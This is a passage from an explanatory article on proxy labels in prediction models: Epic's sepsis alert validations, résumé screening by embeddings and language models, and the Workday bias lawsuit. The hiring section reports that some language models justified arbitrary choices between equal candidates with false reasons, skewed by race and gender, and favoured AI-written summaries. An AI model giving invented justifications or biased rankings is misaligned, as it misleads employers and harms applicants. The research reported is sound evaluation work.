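| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | Culture and sustained antibiotics, with organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

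A culture is a laboratory test for bacteria in blood or another body fluid. Doctors order one when they suspect an infection, so two of these definitions miss any case that no doctor suspected and treated. Under those two definitions, a correct alarm for such a patient would count as a false positive.

The recorded onset time can also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. By that standard, an alarm that sounds three hours before the official onset is four hours late. The real delay could be smaller, because clinicians may suspect sepsis more readily in a survey than on a busy ward.

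### The external validation at Michigan

An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the organisations that supplied its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model this way on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The researchers defined sepsis mainly by clinical criteria and used only scores from before its onset. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

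Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), yet it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). Only 843 of the flagged patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. Most of those 843 had received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 had not, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment might have improved.

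Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and objected to how the researchers handled the alert threshold. A different threshold would change the number of missed cases and false alerts, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The study's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range.

The choice of label better explains the disagreement. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis given its definition of sepsis, but considers a definition based only on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Dutta and colleagues cite a validation at another institution that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. Its patients also differed, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

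### Scores from before the doctors acted

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders tests or treatment before the patient meets the formal criteria. The doctor may learn nothing new from a score that rises after those orders. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeated the Michigan test on 77,582 hospitalisations with three cutoff times, using each patient's highest score before the cutoff. The earliest cutoff was the first order for a blood culture, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis.

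| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, an alert before the first order was about as informative as picking a patient at random.

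Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, because the inputs contain traces of a diagnosis that a doctor already suspects. In an invented example, a doctor suspects sepsis in 10 of 100 patients and orders blood cultures for them. Eight of these patients have sepsis, as do two of the other 90. A model that gives a high score to everyone with a culture order and a low score to everyone else has an AUC of 0.89, but its scores add no information to the doctor's own suspicion. Before the doctor orders the cultures, all 100 patients have the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

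Leakage probably explains only part of the drop at Michigan, because there is less information of every kind early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference of 0.06 is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much Epic's model depended on doctors' suspicions. Early prediction seems to be hard even without leakage, since the comparison model also did worse.

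It is also odd that the AUC was below 0.5, which would mean that the scores ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This may be because a patient without sepsis or any relevant orders could accumulate scores for days, whereas many patients with sepsis had only a few hours before the cutoff. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. But a real alarm has the same problem, because every extra hour adds another chance of a false alarm.

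### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A model can also fail because the hospital or its patients change. Let X be the facts in a patient's record and Y the label. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Researchers distinguish simple forms of distribution shift by which of these parts changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. If a hospital cancels planned operations, the remaining patients are sicker on average. A patient with a given temperature, pulse and set of blood results is as likely to have sepsis as before, but a larger share of patients now have worrying results.

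In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. Sepsis might be more common at one hospital than at another even though patients with sepsis look the same at both. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report a sepsis rate of 2.2% at a hospital in Cleveland and 7.1% at one in Oregon. Suppose that an alarm at each hospital flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. In Cleveland, the share of alerts that are correct is

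(0.6 × 0.022) / (0.6 × 0.022 + 0.1 × 0.978) = 12%

and the same calculation gives 31% for Oregon. The AUC would be the same at both hospitals, so it would not warn the one in Cleveland about its many false alerts.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same facts imply a different risk. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that mortality from sepsis caused by Covid-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9% between the spring of 2020 and late 2022 at five Massachusetts hospitals, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis remained stable. A model trained on the first Covid patients to predict death from sepsis would probably have been too pessimistic about later ones. But if later patients were visibly less ill on arrival, some of the change would count as covariate shift.

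### The alarm at the start of the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares alerts from Epic's model in the third week before each health system's first Covid case with those in the third week after it. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

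Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many low-risk patients were missing, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from higher scores among the patients in hospital.

These figures show covariate shift, since the mix of patients had clearly changed. They don't show whether there was also concept shift, because Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model's AUC was similar for patients with and without Covid, despite a large difference in alerts. The model may therefore have ranked patients about as well as before, while many more of them reached the fixed threshold of 6.

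Many of the new alerts may have been correct according to the label. In Shappell and colleagues' data, 28.2% of hospital patients with Covid met the criteria for sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus. The target was patients who urgently needed that response, and the pandemic weakened the link between the label and this target. If Y is only the label, none of the three kinds of shift describes this problem, so a hospital could miss it even if it checked its model's accuracy against the label every week.

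The number of alerts is easier to monitor because a hospital can count them the same day, without waiting to find out who had sepsis. A sudden doubling is a good reason to investigate, even if it doesn't reveal the cause.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Like a bank's predictions of default, medical predictions can be performative. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects when treatment seems futile, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

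Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. At first everyone gets radiotherapy, and the model learns the resulting survival rates. Then the hospital restricts it to patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
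|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 60% survive | 40% survive | |
| Outcome when everyone is treated | 60% survive | 40% survive | 0.60 |
| Outcome under the new rule | 60% survive | 20% survive | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones. Under the new rule, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71. The model's AUC has improved even though 20 more patients have died within six months.

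A calibration check would reveal this change, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new data, the model would predict 20% and be well calibrated again, and withholding treatment would look even more sensible.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed the outcome it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong if anything besides that outcome matters. A model that led the hospital to stop radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours would leave survival and calibration unchanged but spare those patients the side effects.

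A successful sepsis alarm should lower its own AUC, because doctors treat the patients with high scores. Suppose 100 patients have a 50% risk of death and another 100 have a 10% risk. If the alarm leads to treatment that cuts the first group's risk to 20%, it saves 30 lives, but its AUC for predicting death falls from 0.74 to 0.60. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that effects like this might help explain the low AUC at Michigan. That seems unlikely, since Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 validation excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have generated alerts.

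The label can produce the reverse error. If a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics because of an alert, a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis may now meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. The alert then counts as correct because the doctor acted on it.

### The revised, locally trained model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, takes the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis as its label, and lets each health system train it on local patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

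Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the second version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is much better than the result Kamran and colleagues reported for the first version.

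Health systems still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the alarm would have given no useful alert for any of them, it caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

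Doctors at the four health systems could see the alerts, which may have influenced their orders and therefore the labels. Wong and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from doctors. They still found an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC dropped to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, but the model's precision rose, so the drop isn't clear evidence of leakage.

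The figure of 0.89 also depends on easy comparisons, because more than two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

### Whether alerts save lives

These accuracy figures don't measure whether patients do better with an alarm. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts, only three of which measured clinical outcomes.

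The strongest evidence comes from a much simpler alarm. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomised the order in which 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals switched on an alert that sounded when a patient had at least two of three warning signs. Staff had training in how to respond. About 60,000 adults took part, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, so an alarm can evidently save lives without a sophisticated model if staff know how to respond.

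Trials of more complex alerts were smaller but also had good results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days instead of 22.5). In a Thai trial, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

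Results without randomisation are harder to interpret. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert called TREWS at five hospitals, where mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours. But clinicians may have responded fastest to the most straightforward cases. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026) found lower mortality among patients with serious infections at all four English hospital groups that introduced digital alerts, but other changes in care at the same time could have contributed.

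Epic's first version has one encouraging result. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once staff received its alerts. They warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and doctors then also diagnose 50 mild cases in which nobody dies, mortality falls from 20% to 13% even though no more lives are saved.

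A trial published in June 2026 shows why outcomes should be measured directly. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to give doctors rapid feedback on whether their care met the SEP-1 quality standard. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. With only 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Neither of the two large evaluations of Epic's second version tested its effect on deaths. A hospital system could test this by introducing that version ward by ward in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did.

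## Job applications scored by text similarity and by language models

Employers want to know which applicants would do a job well, but they have to choose before seeing them work. At the first stage, they often have only a résumé and perhaps a cover letter to go on. They never find out how the people they rejected would have performed, whereas a hospital usually finds out within days which patients had sepsis.

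Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, cite a claim that about 90% of employers use automated tools to filter or rank applicants. They suspect that many organisations use general-purpose language models for this without adapting them, but reliable figures are hard to get because companies keep this secret.

Two common methods of scoring job applications need no data on job performance. One measures how closely a résumé resembles the job advertisement, and the other asks a language model to grade or rank applicants. An employer can also train a model on its own records, but the outcomes in those records are proxies too.

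### Past hires and supervisors' ratings as labels

The easiest label to obtain is whether the company hired each past applicant. A model trained on this label learns to imitate past recruiters, including their mistakes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an experimental Amazon tool trained on ten years of the company's résumé data. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned it.

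Supervisors' ratings measure the work more directly, but they also depend on how generously each supervisor rates. Suppose a chain has two shops with equally good staff. The manager in Leeds gives an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, and the manager in York gives 3.5. If the Leeds shop hires mainly from a nearby college, a model trained on all the ratings will score applicants from that college higher, even though the Leeds staff are no better. The chain could subtract each manager's average from that manager's ratings, but that would hide a real difference if one shop did have better staff. The selective labels problem also applies here, because the chain has ratings only for people it hired.

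How long people stay is easier to measure, but a good worker may leave early for a better job. Job platforms have another kind of label, the clicks and replies that candidates receive. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that such data mix a candidate's qualifications with people's preferences and exposure. The same candidate gets more clicks at the top of the first page than on page four.

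Past hiring decisions can also distort the evaluation of a model. Webster describes a comparison in which a specialised hiring model was more accurate than general-purpose language models. According to Castleman and colleagues, that comparison measured accuracy by how much a model's choices overlapped with the candidates previously hired. A model that chose better candidates than the recruiters had would have scored lower on this measure.

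### A résumé and an advertisement as vectors

To score text similarity, software computes an embedding of the job advertisement and one of each résumé, and ranks the résumés by how close their lists of numbers, or vectors, are to the advertisement's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (|a| × |b|)

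Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and |a| is the vector's length, √(a₁² + … + a_d²).

Real embeddings often have a thousand or more entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the advertisement has the vector (4, 3), Ana's résumé has (3, 4) and Ben's has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. Ana's score is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and Ben's is 20/25 = 0.80, so Ana ranks first. If Ben's vector were (10, 0), his score would still be 0.80, because the score depends only on the vectors' directions.

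The score measures how closely a résumé resembles the job advertisement, as a proxy for how well the applicant suits the job. If the software embeds both texts in the same way, an applicant who submitted a copy of the advertisement would get the maximum score of 1, while an experienced nurse with a terse résumé might score much lower.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a more technical problem in some recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Developers often use the cosine of the same vectors to measure similarity, although the systems aren't trained to make the cosine meaningful.

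The table shows how this can go wrong in an invented job recommender. The second version multiplies the applicant's second number by three and divides the jobs' second numbers by three. The third version does the same with the first numbers.

| Version | Applicant | Job A | Job B | Dot product, applicant and A | Cosine, applicant and A | Cosine, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 | 0.98 | 0 |
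| Second number rescaled | (2, 9) | (1, ⅓) | (1, −⅓) | 5 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| First number rescaled | (6, 3) | (⅓, 1) | (⅓, −1) | 5 | 0.71 | −0.8 |

All three versions make the same predictions, but by cosine similarity, jobs A and B are unrelated in the first, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Steck and colleagues show that one common training objective permits any such rescaling, because it penalises large values only in the product of the two sets of vectors. In one extreme case, every item is similar only to itself. A second common objective penalises large values in each set separately and produces unique cosine values, but it is not known whether those are the best measure of similarity.

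They give proofs only for linear models but expect similar or larger problems in deep neural networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. Requiring every vector to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale. Setting the lengths to 1 only after training would not help in the example above, because the cosine formula already divides by them.

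Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that nearly all leading text-search models use vectors of length 1, so the problem is probably more serious for job recommenders trained on clicks than for modern text embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given embedding model, which an employer can use to test its own software.

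### What a vector of fixed length cannot represent

Weller and colleagues study a limit that applies even to well-trained embeddings. Suppose an employer has n résumés and each search returns the best k of them. There are C(n, k) possible shortlists, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If some search has to produce each of these shortlists, with every chosen résumé scoring at least 2γ above every other, the number of entries d must satisfy

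d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

This is because searches for different shortlists need vectors at least 2γ apart, and a sphere with a given number of dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. With γ = 0.1, shortlists of 10 from 100 résumés require vectors with at least 13 dimensions. Shortlists of 1,000 from 100,000 require at least 2,334, but most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000.

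No employer needs every possible shortlist, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a résumé search will fail. The same group also ran an experiment that is more worrying in practice. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with two correct answers. The task resembles a recruiter's search for people who know a certain payroll program. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results.

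The models also failed on a version with only 46 profiles. Vectors with twelve entries can represent all the answers in that version, and the models' vectors had far more, so vector length can't be the whole explanation. Keyword matching, an older method, did almost perfectly on the full test, but its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 profiles together with the questions, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

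These results suggest using embeddings to narrow down a large pool and a language model to read the remaining résumés. But if the embedding stage drops a good applicant, the language model can't correct the mistake.

### Language models as screeners

In the second method, the software gives a language model the advertisement, one or more résumés and an instruction. Webster, for instance, told each system to act as a recruiter with over 20 years of experience and rate the applicant from 1 to 100. The model can in principle distinguish "keen to learn bookkeeping" from experience in bookkeeping, although both are about bookkeeping.

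A score should be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. In 2025, Webster tested the free versions of eight AI platforms with a strong, a middling and a weak résumé, each for a different job. All the systems distinguished these broad levels, and most gave fairly consistent ratings. But when one version of Gemini rated the weak résumé repeatedly, the standard deviation was 29.5% of the average rating. The faster and slower versions of Gemini also gave that résumé ratings nearly 30 points apart.

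Several systems that had seemed relatively unbiased failed a second test of whether they could tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". For example, a tool that gave every applicant a score of 70 would treat all groups equally but be useless for hiring.

Castleman and colleagues tested competence more systematically. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they used language models to write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three of these, and stronger versions by adding one to three qualifications that the employer preferred but did not require. They therefore knew in advance which candidate in each pair was better.

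The paper defines a screener as having criterion validity if it picks the candidate with more relevant qualifications, and discriminant validity if irrelevant facts don't affect its choice. It tests discriminant validity with constructed pairs of candidates who have equal qualifications but different signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. The models could decline to choose, which was the correct answer for equal pairs.

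| Model | Correct choice, one qualification apart | Correct choice, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

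The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. Across all the unequal pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 96% of the time. The closest pairs were much harder for every model and may matter most in practice, because many applicants for a competitive job have nearly the same qualifications.

When Llama 3.3 70B was wrong, it had usually declined to choose. It picked the weaker candidate in only about 2% of unequal pairs, compared with about 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. An employer could pass the undecided cases to a recruiter, but would have no warning about the wrong choices. Many real systems don't let the model decline. When the researchers required a choice between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to choose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason,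 such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

Scores fell somewhat on real résumés from an online forum. For software jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92% and GPT-5 from 94% to 87%. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can match a résumé to a list of requirements. Psychologists usually reserve the term "criterion validity" for agreement with an outside outcome, such as later job performance, and this test includes none. A model that favours graduates will pass the test if the employer asks for a degree, even when the degree makes no difference to the job.

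### The same candidate in a different layout

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether a model's decisions stay the same when a résumé changes in ways unrelated to ability. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each. Each candidate had an ordinary résumé with bullet points and four variants: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI writing, and one with layout errors like those software makes when extracting text from a file. An automatic check removed variants that changed the facts.

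Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won the comparison. The most valid model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs with a known order. But 29.6% of its decisions changed when only the presentation changed. For the other models, this share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

A changed decision can correct an error as well as introduce one. About a fifth of the pairs were between candidates of the same level, where either choice may be harmless, and the count of changes includes ties that became preferences. But with a rate like this, the choice of template could decide whether an applicant near the cutoff gets an interview.

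Two keyword-matching methods changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions across the variants, partly because the variants kept most of the keywords. They ranked the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs, so this consistency doesn't make them good screeners.

All these results come from older models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have replaced Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with stronger ones, and Chen and Xiao's models were about two years old when they published their study in September 2026. Newer and larger models generally did better in Castleman and colleagues' tests, so current ones would probably choose the better candidate more often. It is less clear whether they would be more consistent. Mistral 7B had the second-highest validity in Chen and Xiao's test but also the second-highest rate of changed decisions, so an employer would have to test validity and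 consistency separately.

### Applications written with AI

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the model that screens those résumés may favor them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose which was stronger.

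The larger models picked résumé summaries they had written far more often than summaries written by people. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, Xu and colleagues found a bias of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between the two summaries' chances of selection, so a model with a bias of 82% would pick its own summary 91% of the time. Human judges compared some of the same pairs, and the models tended to pick their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human-written ones.

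The evidence that models prefer AI writing in general is stronger than the evidence that each prefers its own. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own, and the differences between AI models were mostly much smaller than those between AI and human writing. Either preference would put a person who writes without AI at a similar disadvantage.

The researchers estimated the effect on hiring by simulating pools of ten applicants, five with human-written summaries and five with AI-written ones, who competed for four interviews. Across the 24 occupations, applicants with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage is probably smaller in a real job market, because real résumés differ in their facts and the summary is only one part of a résumé.

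An instruction to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Combining the main model's vote with those of two very small models reduced it further, to 30% and 23%. However, the two small models can outvote the main one, and small models are often worse at recognising good candidates. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, had a validity of only 55% in Chen and Xiao's test. Voting may therefore reduce bias partly by making the choice more random.

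Writing tools also affect what employers can learn about an applicant from a well-written application. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

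Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because workers who spent more time on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Economists call this kind of tailoring a costly signal. It works because the effort is easier or more worthwhile for able workers, so less able workers don't find it worth imitating.

Language models removed most of the effort of tailoring a proposal. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. In the later data, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker completed the job, and employers were willing to pay much less for it. The Kenyan experiment had the same problem with phone behaviours that were easy to change, but here a new technology made tailoring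 easy after it had been informative for years.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5%. The simulation leaves out other effects, such as AI making the workers more productive.

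A score based on text similarity is especially vulnerable to tools that read the job post, because they can easily increase the similarity. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of Freelancer.com, measured tailoring by how closely an application's text matched the job post.

### Evidence from real hiring decisions

Some algorithms have improved hiring in practice. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned the answers into a recommendation, and people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled the recommendations ended up with hires who left sooner. Length of employment is an imperfect proxy for performance, but a reasonable one in jobs where constant turnover is a major cost.

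*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2018) describes a field experiment with applicants for software jobs. A model trained on a company's past applicants picked people who passed interviews more often than those picked by human screeners, and who were more productive once hired. The model could improve on the screeners because their inconsistent past decisions had let some unusual applicants through, so the data showed how such people performed.

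Both systems learned from the outcomes of earlier applicants or workers, so their success is weak evidence that a general-purpose language model or a similarity score that hasn't learned from such outcomes would also succeed. Zhao and Wei similarly argue that a better result in tests on past data does not prove that a company will hire better people.

Evidence about fairness doesn't show whether the candidates who pass are good at their jobs either. Webster cites a study of 60 hiring models at 26 employers, covering about 400,000 candidates, in which Black candidates passed at 0.93 times the rate of White candidates. That is well above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb, although the study's authors are affiliated with the platform.

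### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal dispute over such software is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's products. Mobley alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also says that it kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

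So far the court has ruled only on which claims may proceed and who may join them, not on whether the allegations are true. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it let claims under California law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

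Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The dispute covers three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the position, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them and each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues that employers made every decision and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people.

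The first argument matters if it is true, because a score can't have harmed an applicant who was never scored. The second is weaker. In the hospital study of care management, doctors made the final choice for most patients but corrected little of the score's racial gap. Recruiters may likewise correct little if they have hundreds of applications and read only those at the top of the list.

Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This comparison is weak evidence because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. A useful test would compare rejection rates by age, with and without the disputed features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data obtained for the case don't include it.

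Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Neither motion is about whether a close match between a résumé and a job posting identifies good workers, so a ruling for Workday would not show that it does.

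## Personality inferred from résumés, faces and video

Some hiring software scores an applicant's personality instead of comparing a résumé with a job advertisement. Much of it uses the Big Five, the most widely accepted set of traits in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so developers have to train their models on an indirect measure of them.

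Developers usually get the personality scores they train a model on from questionnaires. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, collected photographs of 12,447 volunteers who had also answered questions about their own personalities, and trained neural networks to predict the answers from the faces. Developers can also ask observers to watch a video and rate how organised or sociable the speaker seems, in which case the model learns to predict the observers' impressions. Either way, the finished model takes only a photo, a text or a video as input, and the employer treats its output as a fact about the applicant.

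Suppose Lena applies to manage a warehouse. The employer wants to know how well she would run it and uses her conscientiousness as a proxy. Her answers to a questionnaire would be a proxy for her conscientiousness, but she never filled one out. The software's score is a third proxy, standing in for the answers she would have given. Some products add a fourth, a "match score" that compares her profile with an ideal candidate's. The recruiter may have defined that ideal by picking a current employee.

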